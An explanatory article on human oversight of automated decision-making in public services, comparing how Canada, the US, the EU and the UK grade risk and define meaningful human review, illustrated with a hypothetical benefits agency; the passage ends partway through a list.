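# Human oversight of public AI services: contestability, monitoring and when human review is needed

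## Where people fit in an automated public service

Human oversight of a public AI service means all the ways people supervise the software a public body uses to deal with the public, and can change what that software does. The software may approve a visa application, refuse a benefit, select a business for inspection or answer a question about tax. Oversight is closely tied to contestability, the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and get it changed if it is wrong. Both matter more as the number of cases grows, because officials cannot closely examine millions of cases, and a wrong refusal may leave someone unable to pay the rent. What a person should do, and when, depends first on what the service does.

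### From answering questions to deciding claims

Some services, such as GOV.UK Chat, only give information and make no decisions about people. The British government launched GOV.UK Chat in its mobile app in May 2026 to answer questions in everyday language, using the 80,000 pages of official guidance on GOV.UK. The Government Digital Service, which built the assistant, says in its launch announcement, *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), that it does not attempt to give advice and sends users to the original guidance when they should check an answer.

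Other services take part in decisions. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, has run more than 7 million applications through its automated tools, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The tools sort applications by complexity and identify the straightforward, low-risk ones. IRCC also uses AI to sort about 4 million emails a year by subject, a task much further removed from visa decisions.

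An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or recommends one to an official. When the system recommends and an official decides, it is usually called decision support. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives this distinction little weight. It counts a decision as partly automated whenever a system contributes to it, even if the contribution is only a score or a summary that an officer reads. Whether the rules apply depends on how close the system is to a decision, and hardly at all on the type of technology. For example, they cover a chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action, but not one that directs clients to government websites.

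Summaries are included because they can affect a decision even when a person makes it. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by the campaign group Open Rights Group, found that Britain's Home Office uses two generative AI tools in every asylum decision, one to summarise the claimant's case and one to search policy. An official still makes the decision, but if the summary leaves out an arrest that the claimant described, an official who relies on it will decide the case without taking the arrest into account.

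In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, uses the term "quasi-automation" for processes that are in effect automated because officials accept an output mainly because a system produced it (automation bias). Its example is a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, adopted in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation and frequently followed the rating. A careful officer with a good tool would also agree with it most of the time, so frequent agreement does not prove deference. Still, the EDPS takes the cautious view that where officials rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should supervise the system as if it were deciding alone.

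### A hypothetical benefits agency

An invented case makes the positions easier to compare. Suppose a benefits agency handles 100,000 claims a year, and that its system, with nobody checking it, would produce these results:

| | Claimant entitled | Claimant not entitled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 69,000 | 1,000 | 70,000 |
| Refused | 3,000 | 27,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 72,000 | 28,000 | 100,000 |

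The system gets 4% of all claims wrong, but errors are more common among refusals (one in ten) than approvals (about one in seventy). A refusal is also an adverse decision, meaning one that refuses, reduces, ends or penalises, so the person refused has an immediate reason to care. A real agency would not know that there were 3,000 wrong refusals and 1,000 wrong approvals. It would have to estimate these numbers by having experts decide a random sample of claims afresh.

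The same agency also runs an assistant that answers questions about office hours. A wrong answer from it usually means a wasted trip. Governments grade services by impact, and they would rate these two services very differently.

### When a person must act

Three common labels for automated services differ in when a person has to act. With a human in the loop, a person must act in each case before the decision takes effect. With a human on the loop, decisions take effect automatically while a person watches and can step in. In fully automated operation, nobody has to act in any case or monitor decisions as they are made.

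Usage varies. Three American law professors, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, count anyone who takes part in a single, particular decision made with an algorithm. That takes in some people whom others would place on the loop, and it includes people who have no real influence on the result. They chose the loose definition on purpose, because lawmakers so often put a person into a process without checking that the person can achieve anything there. (Some legal tests of human involvement are stricter.)

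They also think any such definition misleads, because it depends on where one draws the loop. In their example, if the task is moving a lift up and down, lifts lost their humans when the operators went, but if the task includes choosing the floor, a human is still in charge. An agency handling benefit claims could similarly say that an official is in the loop because one signs the refusal letter, even if no official took part in the sorting that decided which claims needed a closer look.

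A single service can also use different levels of human involvement for different decisions. In January 2026 CMS, the US agency that runs the Medicare health insurance programme, began a six-state trial called WISeR. Technology companies check whether certain procedures, such as knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis, meet Medicare's rules before Medicare pays. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, a human clinician must review every refusal, while the aim is to automate approvals wherever possible. Canada's visa tools can likewise approve the eligibility part of a simple application, but they cannot refuse an application or recommend a refusal, according to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister.

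At the benefits agency, reviewing only refusals is appealing because officials would read just 30% of the claims and could catch up to 75% of the errors. They would not see the remaining 1,000 errors, all of which are wrong approvals.

### Prior review, review on request, monitoring and the power to stop

"Human oversight" often runs together four arrangements that do different work. WISeR happens to have a version of each.

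In prior review, a person examines a single case before the decision takes effect, as the clinician does when reading each proposed refusal. This can prevent harm entirely, which later checks cannot be relied on to do, so the EDPS regards supervision at this stage as the most consequential kind. It is also the most expensive, because every case adds work.

Review on request means examining a single case after the affected person asks for it. Under WISeR, a provider can resubmit a refused request as often as it likes and can ask to discuss the case with a reviewing physician. Patients and providers can also appeal against a denied claim. In *How AI can learn from the law*, Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023) consider using people only at this stage, as in an appeal court. If one in ten of the agency's refused claimants asks for a review, officials read 3,000 files instead of 30,000. But if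 those who ask are no more likely than the rest to have a good case, officials will see only 300 of the 3,000 wrong refusals. They would probably do somewhat better, since people with strong claims have more reason to complain. Wrongly refused claimants who do not ask still go without the money, and some of them will never have understood that they could ask.

Continuous monitoring is regular measurement of a live system's errors and effects, with set responses when they pass a limit. It checks the system as a whole and may do little for any one claimant. CMS audits the companies' determinations and lowers their payments for inaccurate ones. GOV.UK Chat relies heavily on monitoring. It takes 10.7 seconds on average to produce an answer, so no official reads the answer before it is sent. Subject experts and automated tools score answers instead, and the score has risen from 76% to 90%, according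 to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). An assistant for office hours could run the same way.

When monitoring checks only a sample of decisions about people, it does not help those outside the sample. If experts at the benefits agency decided 1,000 randomly chosen refusals afresh, they would get a fair estimate of the error rate and find about 100 wrong refusals, which they could correct. About 2,900 other people who were wrongly refused would be no better off. The EDPS raises this problem, noting that sampling checks decisions only after they are made and that people whose cases are not picked may suffer errors that nobody notices.

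According to the Open Rights Group, Home Office experts checked just 0.3% of the AI-written asylum summaries produced between April and July. That rate gives individual claimants almost no protection, but whether it is adequate for measurement depends on how many summaries the experts checked and how they chose them.

The power to stop is the authority to pause the system, withdraw it or return to an earlier version. Suppose an update makes the benefits system refuse everyone whose payslip comes in a new format. Reviewers might overturn those refusals one by one, and monitoring might show the refusal rate jumping, but the refusals will continue until someone with the authority reverses the update. Officials who review single cases seldom have that authority. CMS can sanction a company with a high rate of inaccuracy by expelling it from WISeR, but terminating a contract is slower than switching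 off a system.

### Why put a person there at all

Lawmakers who call for a human in the loop rarely explain what they want the human to do. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles the human could play, and acknowledge that some are not admirable.

The most obvious role for people is correction, which covers three different jobs. An official may catch a plain mistake, such as a misread payslip, adapt a general rule to unusual circumstances, such as a claimant missing an appointment because of a hospital stay, or counter a bias, such as a system refusing one group more often because past decisions did. The paper's cautionary example is MiDAS, software that Michigan's unemployment agency used to look for fraud. Without human involvement, it flagged people, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked, and treated silence as grounds to start taking their wages and tax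 refunds. A later audit found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and the error rate was still high with human review.

Crootof and colleagues warn of what they call the MABA-MABA trap, named after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The trap is to assume that adding a person to a system adds only the person's strengths. It also adds human slowness and inattention, as well as new errors when the person and the machine hand over to each other.

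Several human roles concern how people are treated, regardless of whether the decision is accurate. A person can give reasons for a refusal, which helps the claimant decide whether to accept or challenge it. A person may also protect the claimant's dignity. In the strong version of this argument, a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human, a view the legal scholar Tal Zarsky rejects as "neo-Luddite". In the weaker version, which the authors find more acceptable, the person does something useful for the claimant, such as listening to an account of unusual circumstances.

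A person can fairly be held responsible for a final decision only if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make it. Otherwise they become a "liability sponge", there to take the blame. Time is the easiest of the four to check. In the Prince Albert Daily Herald's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, an immigration lawyer cites internal figures suggesting that Canadian officers spend under two minutes on each temporary resident application. At two minutes each, one official could sign all 30,000 of the benefits agency's refusals in 1,000 hours, less than a working year, but might not be able to answer for them.

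The other roles are more varied. A person can provide backup when the system breaks down (resilience), slow a process that would otherwise run too fast (friction), or help the public use the system, as a clerk does by entering the details and explaining the result (interface). A "stand-in" is there to show that somebody did something about the risk, and a "warm body" is there to preserve a job.

These roles require different powers. To correct errors, a person must be able to change the result. To give honest reasons, they must understand how the system reached the result but need not be able to change it. To take the blame, they only need to be present. An arrangement can therefore serve one purpose well and another badly. Suppose the benefits agency appoints a kind, well-informed official who cannot reverse decisions to telephone every refused claimant and explain the refusal. The claimants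 get reasons and some respect, but all 3,000 wrong refusals stand. If an expert instead decides every refusal afresh from the file, many errors may disappear, but no claimant gets to speak to anyone, and those still refused learn nothing more about why.

Canada's visa system shows the same split in practice. Trained IRCC officers make every refusal and remain accountable for it. IRCC also teaches them not to refuse a file just because the tool did not approve it. Yet an applicant has no formal way to challenge the sorting label, according to another lawyer in the Prince Albert Daily Herald, and applicants rarely learn how their file moved through the system. Making an officer responsible for the refusal does not let the applicant find out whether the sorting influenced it.

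Crootof and colleagues recommend that lawmakers state the intended role whenever they require human involvement, partly so that others can judge whether the arrangement works. For the benefits agency, the role changes what counts as success. If the officials are there to correct errors, the agency should find out how many of the 3,000 wrong refusals they overturn, and how many of the 27,000 correct ones. If they are there to give claimants a hearing, good results on that measure would not be enough.

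## How risk is graded and what each grade requires

Governments grade AI services by risk and attach duties to each grade. The grade determines whether an official must be involved in each decision or lighter checks are enough. In a checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) says that processing likely to put people's rights at high risk needs more formal, robust and fail-safe oversight, while lower-risk uses may justify a lighter approach. It is difficult to tell the two apart. If a government grades a service too low, the service may lose a human decision-maker it needed. Grading it too high takes up officials' time that would do more good elsewhere.

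### What makes a service risky

Risk grades usually depend on how badly an error would hurt someone, whether anyone can undo the harm, how long it lasts, how many people it reaches, how vulnerable they are, and how much the system's output influences the decision.

The reversibility of a harm is hard to rate because it depends partly on how fast the agency finds its mistakes. If the agency wrongly refuses a benefit, it can pay the arrears later, but a claimant who has been evicted in the meantime does not get the home back. Vulnerability also matters because someone who is seriously ill, or who struggles to read official letters, is less likely to notice an error and challenge it, so the error lasts longer.

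How much a system's output influences a decision is hard to judge from an organisation chart, because the official who formally decides may defer to the system in practice.

A scheme also needs a rule for combining the factors, since it is not obvious whether a service that could ruin ten people is worse than one that could inconvenience 100,000. Canada adds up points, the United States applies a yes-or-no test, the European Union lists purposes, and Australia rates likelihood and consequence.

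### Canada's points

Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire before they put an automated decision system into use. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, which together give a raw score of up to 169 points:

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
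| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The impact questions cover most of the factors above. Under the wording in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), departments rate the effects of a decision from reversible to irreversible and from brief to perpetual. They rate its impact on rights, dignity, health and economic interests separately, and the project questions include whether the service deals with disadvantaged groups. Departments report scale as the proportion of clients to whom the system applies, not the number. A system applied to all 500 clients of a small programme therefore falls in the top band, while one applied to a tenth of 5 million clients falls in the bottom band, although it reaches 500,000 people.

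The score, as a percentage of the maximum, gives one of four levels, and the level determines what people must do:

| Level | Score | Typical effects of the decision | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | No person need take part in each decision |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | No person need take part in each decision |
| III | 51–75% | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person must make the final decision |
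| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | A person must make the final decision |

The human involvement shown here follows the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. At Levels III and IV, the directive also requires human intervention at specific points in the process. According to its *Progress on AI in government*, the Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, partly to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials.

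The draft amendments in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) kept the dividing line between Levels II and III but described the human role on each side more fully. At Level II and below, people would take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system. The directive had simply permitted automation at these levels, so the change would move them closer to a human-on-the-loop arrangement, though quality assurance does not necessarily involve watching decisions as the system makes them. At Level III and above, people would review the system's decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness and make the final decision.

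The human role in each case is the same at Levels III and IV, so for someone waiting for a decision, the 50% threshold between Levels II and III matters most. Levels III and IV differ in who must approve and review the system. The head of the department approves a Level III system, while a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. At least one outside expert must review a system at Level II or III, and at least two at Level IV.

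### How mitigation can remove the decision-maker

Suppose the benefits agency were Canadian and its claims system had a raw score of 90. That is 53% of 169, which puts the system at Level III, so an official must make the final decision on all 100,000 claims.

The agency then answers 41 further questions about what it has done to reduce the risks. In the October 2025 version of the tool these are worth up to 75 points, 10 for consultation and 65 for measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. If the agency earns at least 80% of the points, it deducts 15% from the raw score:

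90 × 0.85 = 76.5, and 76.5 ÷ 169 = 45%.

The system is now at Level II, so officials don't have to decide any claims. The agency needs 60 mitigation points to reach this level, because with 59 it gets no deduction and officials must still decide claims. (A revision in May 2026 raised the maximum to 77 points, so the threshold is now 62.) On the same 169-point scale, the deduction lowers any system with a raw score of 87 to 99 from Level III to Level II.

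Such a rule is defensible because an audit trail, tested data and a working appeal route make a service safer, and departments have more reason to invest in them if doing so lowers the score. The deduction is also limited, so a system with a raw score of 110 stays at Level III however many mitigation points it earns. Level II permits automation but does not require it, so a department can still keep officials in its decisions, as IRCC does for visa refusals.

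Measures can qualify for the deduction without doing the job of the person they replace. Removing names from data protects privacy and can count towards the 60 points, but it does not help a claimant whose payslip the system has misread. Consultation may improve the system's design but still leave nobody to notice an unusual case. If the Level III requirement is meant to catch individual errors, the deduction should depend on evidence that something else catches them.

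### Ways to get the grade wrong

Departments following the tool's instructions should give an unknown answer the lowest score available. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But it can understate the risk when applied to risk questions, since a team that does not know whether wrong refusals are difficult to reverse has to score them as easily reversible.

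In the worked example, this could matter as much as the whole mitigation section. If the agency did not know the answers to a few risk questions, and the true answers were worth six points more than the lowest options, its raw score would be 84 instead of 90. That is just under 50%, so the system would be graded Level II without any mitigation. The agency could therefore avoid 100,000 human decisions a year by leaving those answers unknown.

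The instruction is partly justified at the design stage, when a team cannot know everything and a high provisional grade might stop useful work. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also requires a second assessment before launch, to check that the results match the system as built. The 2025 wording also lets a team answer "unsure" to some questions, such as whether training data are biased, and explain why. But at the second assessment there is little reason to score an unknown risk as low. Scoring it at the highest value until the department has evidence for a lower one would give the team a reason to investigate.

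A weakness of adding points is that a low score in one area can offset a high score in another. Impact and decision together carry at most 60 points, or 36% of the total. A system could have the worst possible score for its effects on people and still be at Level II if it scored nothing for its project, design and data. No real benefits system would score nothing there, since it handles personal information, but the data area carries more points than the impact area, so a low data score can still lower the grade of a system that makes dangerous decisions. A minimum grade for any decision with irreversible effects would prevent this, and would fit the directive's description of Level IV better than the points do.

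Low grades are often sensible. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that helps prioritize employment insurance recalculations show a raw score of 30 and Level I, under an older version of the questionnaire. Officers go ahead with a recalculation if the client asks about the file, so the main risk is delay. Level I seems fair if waiting does people little harm and they know they can ask, but it would be less fair if the files at the bottom of the queue belonged to people who were owed money they needed for rent.

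A grade can also become wrong after launch, as it would if the agency's office-hours assistant started telling people whether they qualified for a benefit. Canadian departments must update their assessments when a system's functions or scope change. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that handle many cases, operate in changing conditions or are graded Level III or IV. According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, the officials who oversee the questionnaire call it a work in progress.

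### The American "principal basis" test

The United States uses a single special class, high-impact AI, instead of degrees of risk. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for federal agencies, defined this class in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), its memorandum M-25-21. A use is high-impact if the output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights, safety or access to government services. The definition covers the severity of the effect and how much the decision or action depends on the output, but it does not explicitly include reversibility, duration or the number of people affected.

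The memorandum lists 15 categories of use in which AI is presumed high-impact if it serves as a principal basis for a decision or action. They include deciding requests for important benefits, detecting benefit fraud, assessing the risk posed by visa and asylum applicants, and screening applicants for federal jobs. An agency can rebut the presumption, but an official must explain in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer why the use does not meet the definition of high-impact, and the agency must publish a summary.

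This test doesn't apply to some consequential software, because OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that follow only rules written by people. For example, M-25-21 would not cover a program that applies an income limit to every claim, even though a mistyped limit could make it refuse thousands of people. Canada's directive would cover it, because its definition of an automated decision system includes rules-based systems.

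For a high-impact use, an agency must carry out at least these practices:

- test the system before launch and plan how to reduce its risks
- assess its likely impact, have someone outside the development team review the assessment, and have a named official sign to accept the risk
- monitor the live system
- train and assess the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
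- give affected people access to timely human review and appeal, where appropriate
- offer users and the public a way to give feedback, where appropriate.

Oversight can be suitable without a person approving each output. OMB gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act at once to prevent harm, so the agency has to arrange oversight in some other way. A benefits refusal is seldom that urgent, since a few hours' delay for a proper check would rarely do more harm than a wrong refusal. But the memorandum lets the agency choose whether a person approves each refusal, whereas Canada's directive would require a person to make the final decision at Level III.

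The Chief AI Officer can waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must make the decision in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and certify each year that the waiver is still valid. Limited pilots have a separate exemption.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that their high-impact uses followed the practices, and had to stop using any system that did not. The reach of this requirement depends on how agencies classify their uses. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, told FedScoop in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) that agencies' most recent lists of AI uses often treated a tool as not high-impact if it did not directly make the decision. That reading is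 narrower than the definition, which also covers a tool whose output is a principal basis for a decision someone else makes.

The way the work is organised adds to the risk of misgrading. OMB makes the Chief AI Officer responsible both for promoting AI in the agency and for the process that determines which uses are high-impact. An independent reviewer must examine the impact assessment, but an agency has to write one only after it accepts that a use is high-impact. If it wrongly decides that a use is not high-impact, that decision may get no independent review, though publication gives outsiders a chance to object.

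### How a hiring tool leaves the high-impact class

Federal recruitment shows how an agency can argue that its use of AI falls outside the class. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the US government, found that agencies were too cautious about the standard. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM complains that hiring takes 87 days on average and presents AI as a way to speed it up. Grading the risk too high keeps posts empty and applicants waiting.

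OPM's memo *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (27 August 2026) covers tools that draft job advertisements, summarise and screen applications, check files before an offer, and analyse completed recruitment. OPM considers these uses generally not high-impact if certain conditions are met. The tools that screen applicants are the most contentious, because OMB presumes pre-employment screening is high-impact.

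OPM's argument starts from the word "basis". If an official independently examines the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and reaches a conclusion, the official's work justifies the decision and the AI output only informs it. OPM accepts that human oversight alone does not exempt a use. A use can remain high-impact even if a person formally approves every result, because the grade depends on where the justification actually comes from.

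Suppose a tool reads 400 applications and recommends rejecting 300 for lack of the minimum qualifications. To take this use out of the high-impact class, an official must review each application as a whole, compare it with the requirement and justify the rejection from the application itself. OPM says the agency should treat the use as high-impact if the official's recorded reasons merely restate the tool's without a check against the application, or if the tool produces a score and the certifying official cannot review how it was derived.

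These conditions require more than a signature, and OPM's reading fits the text of M-25-21, which allows for AI to be used in a sensitive process without being a principal basis for the outcome. The conditions are difficult to meet in practice, because reviewing the 300 rejections at five minutes each would take 25 hours. An official who finishes in one hour has spent an average of 12 seconds on each application, and it is hard to believe that the official's own reading justified the result. A tool can legitimately save some time by pointing to the right page of an application, but large savings suggest that the official is relying on it for more than that.

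Anex-Ries welcomed the guidance as a generally positive step that gives agencies clear instructions, but objected to this part of it. A tool that assesses and summarises applicants and makes recommendations about them is likely to strongly influence who gets the job, yet under OPM's reading it can still be exempt from the minimum practices. If the tool were classed as high-impact, the agency could still use it but would have to test and monitor it.

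The exemption is also partly circular. It depends on officials reviewing applications independently, but it removes OMB's requirements to train those officials and to monitor the system, and monitoring could show whether their reviews are independent. OPM fills some of the gap by asking agencies to establish accuracy through sampling, especially of rejections. Its model wording for the written determination also has agencies reconsider if an audit shows that the review is not working as described, but agencies do not have to use that wording. An agency that wants the exemption should have to produce evidence from sampling or audits regularly, because a description of the workflow written before launch cannot show how officials will behave when they have a backlog.

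### The European Union's list of purposes

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, bans a few practices, places heavy duties on high-risk systems, requires transparency about some others, such as chatbots, and places few or no duties on most of the rest. The most important part for public services is Annex III, which lists high-risk uses in eight areas. It includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also covers systems that help authorities examine asylum, visa and residence applications, and many uses in policing, education and employment.

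A system on the list can still escape under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. It must also fit one of four descriptions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as by polishing the language of a finished report
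- it detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- it does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing or translating a file.

A system on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate things such as their finances, health or behaviour. Many benefits systems therefore cannot claim an exception. The developer normally classifies the system and must document its reasons if it claims an exception.

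The preparatory exception is the most open to dispute. A program that makes an asylum file searchable seems to qualify. A program that summarises the claimant's account, like the Home Office's, may also look preparatory, but an omission from the summary could materially influence the decision. It is safer to classify a program by what would happen if its output were wrong than by how the procurement papers describe its task.

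Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that match each system's risks, autonomy and context. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Some of these organisations, including public bodies, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights.

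None of this amounts to a general requirement for prior review of every case. An agency could try to meet Article 14 with human-on-the-loop supervision, provided the people watching could detect problems and intervene. The article explicitly requires individual checks only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database, which supports this reading. In those cases, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

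Benefit refusals, though, would be hard to supervise effectively from a distance. A wrong refusal often looks like a correct one until somebody reads the file, so a person who sees only totals could miss most of the agency's 3,000 errors. Article 14 does not specify prior review, but an agency that rejects that option has to explain how its overseers would find such errors in time.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, Article 14 does not apply to these systems, but European public bodies can use the classification to see what they need to prepare for.

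### Whether a reviewer should lower the grade

Adding a human reviewer has very different effects under these schemes. In Canada, the directive applies even where an officer makes the final decision. A reviewer may reduce the score slightly, because one of the impact questions is whether the automation is full or partial. In the EU, the exceptions depend mainly on the task the system performs, so having an official review the output of a system that evaluates eligibility would not normally change the system's class. In the United States, OMB likewise allows a use to be classed as high-impact with or without human oversight. In practice, however, a reviewer whose judgement is independent enough can take the use out of that class, and then none of the seven minimum practices are required.

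Australia's Digital Transformation Agency offers federal agencies an AI impact assessment tool based on two ratings, the likelihood of a harm and its consequence. Agencies can do a short assessment if all the ratings are low, but higher ratings lead to a full one. A good reviewer can reduce the likelihood of a wrong refusal, but not its consequence for a claimant when the reviewer misses the error. The grade therefore depends on whether the agency rates likelihood before or after taking the reviewer into account.

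Human review should arguably count when a service is graded, because risk includes the probability of harm and review can lower it. If officials at the benefits agency overturned 80% of the wrong refusals, 600 would remain instead of 3,000, and it would be odd to grade the service as though nobody were checking. Ignoring good review also gives agencies less reason to pay for it.

But if the officials overturned only 10%, 2,700 wrong refusals would remain, and the agency does not know which figure is right when it fills in its assessment. Another problem is that governments grade a service partly to find out whether it needs a human reviewer. If promising a reviewer lowers the grade to one that does not require a reviewer, the agency can later remove the reviewer who justified the lower grade.

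It is better to grade the service as if nobody reviewed its decisions, and then to lighten the duties attached to that grade if human review proves effective. An agency could show this with an audit sample in which its officials overturned most wrong refusals without reversing many correct ones. It might then report less often or need fewer outside experts. It should not be able to use those results to remove the officials, since the low error rate would depend on their review.

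## When human involvement counts in law

Under European and British data protection law, claimants have certain rights when software alone refuses their claim, including the right to have an official review the decision. They may lose those rights if an official takes a real part in the refusal.

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the distinction between decisions made with and without a person to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from relying solely on automated processing in decisions that assess human behaviour. The EU turned the idea into a general right in 1995. The aim is to keep a human answerable for decisions that change people's lives. Limiting extra protection to decisions made without a person makes sense only if the people involved in other decisions do something useful. Otherwise, claimants lose the protection without benefiting from human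 involvement.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions about a person that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a benefit has a legal effect, but giving someone the wrong office hours does not.

The law firm Bristows writes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the EU's Court of Justice reads Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The European Commission has tried to change that reading, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announces member states' position on simplifying data protection law, so the text may change.

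There are three exceptions. An organisation may let software decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. A benefits agency would normally need legal authorisation, since a claimant who needs the money for rent cannot freely refuse consent. The authorising law must contain suitable protections. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the GDPR requires at least that the person can obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

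The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for breaking the prohibition by automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, as the European Data Protection Board reports in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, the Court of Justice limited how far an organisation can avoid Article 22 by having software produce only a score and leaving the decision to somebody else. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and that the lender made the decision. On that view, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation under these rules, even though it knew how the score worked, and the lender would have to explain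 a score it had not produced. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the passage in which the Court saw a risk of "circumventing" Article 22 and leaving a gap in legal protection.

The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court relied on this finding to treat the score as a decision (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Article 22 would be much harder to apply to a score that lenders often disregarded.

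Public bodies divide work in similar ways. If a tax authority calculated fraud scores and a benefits agency stopped payments to nearly everyone with a high score, the tax authority could itself be making automated decisions, even if it never contacted the claimants. The Court's reasoning plausibly also applies when an official follows a score from the agency's own software, because splitting a decision between software and an official can leave the same gap in legal protection as splitting it between two companies.

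Officials who often agree with a system do not necessarily rely on it heavily. At the hypothetical benefits agency, 3,000 of the 30,000 recommended refusals are wrong, so a perfect reviewer would still confirm the other 90%. Officials who confirmed 99% would overturn only 300, leaving at least 2,700 wrong refusals in place. No one could tell from the two confirmation rates alone which officials were deferring to the system.

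### Britain's Articles 22A to 22D

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened this part of it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, calls the new rules "a right of challenge with safeguards" rather than a prohibition with exceptions, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. Data protection law would now allow the benefits agency to let software refuse all 30,000 claims, provided the safeguards are in place and the decisions fall outside two restrictions.

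The more important restriction concerns special category data, such as health or ethnicity. An organisation can use such data to fully automate a significant decision only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. An agency that wanted to automate refusals of a disability benefit would therefore need legal authority and a public interest ground. The other restriction stops organisations from fully automating significant decisions on the basis of a "recognised legitimate interest", a purpose the law approves in advance. This would rarely affect a benefits agency, which would normally rely on its official functions.

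When software makes a significant decision alone, Article 22C requires the organisation to let the person:

- receive information about the decision
- make representations about it
- obtain human intervention
- contest it.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), part of its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), says that the information given to people must explain the particular decision, not just the system in general. Human intervention means review on request, so spot checks that claimants cannot request do not satisfy this safeguard. The agency must respond within a month, or three months if the request is complex. A month may be too long for someone who cannot pay the rent, which is a reason to prefer review before a decision takes effect, even where the law allows review afterwards.

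Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that a particular arrangement does or does not count as meaningful human involvement. They could therefore change whether a decision counts as solely automated even if officials' role in it stays the same.

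The intelligence services have a much weaker test. Their decisions are not "entirely automated" if the process gives a person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision, even if nobody uses it.

### Tests of meaningful involvement

EU data protection authorities said in 2017 that human involvement must be more than "a token review". The fullest British account is the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a consultation draft published in March. The regulator was still describing its guidance on the subject as forthcoming in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report published in November. Under the draft, the person involved should:

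- review the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
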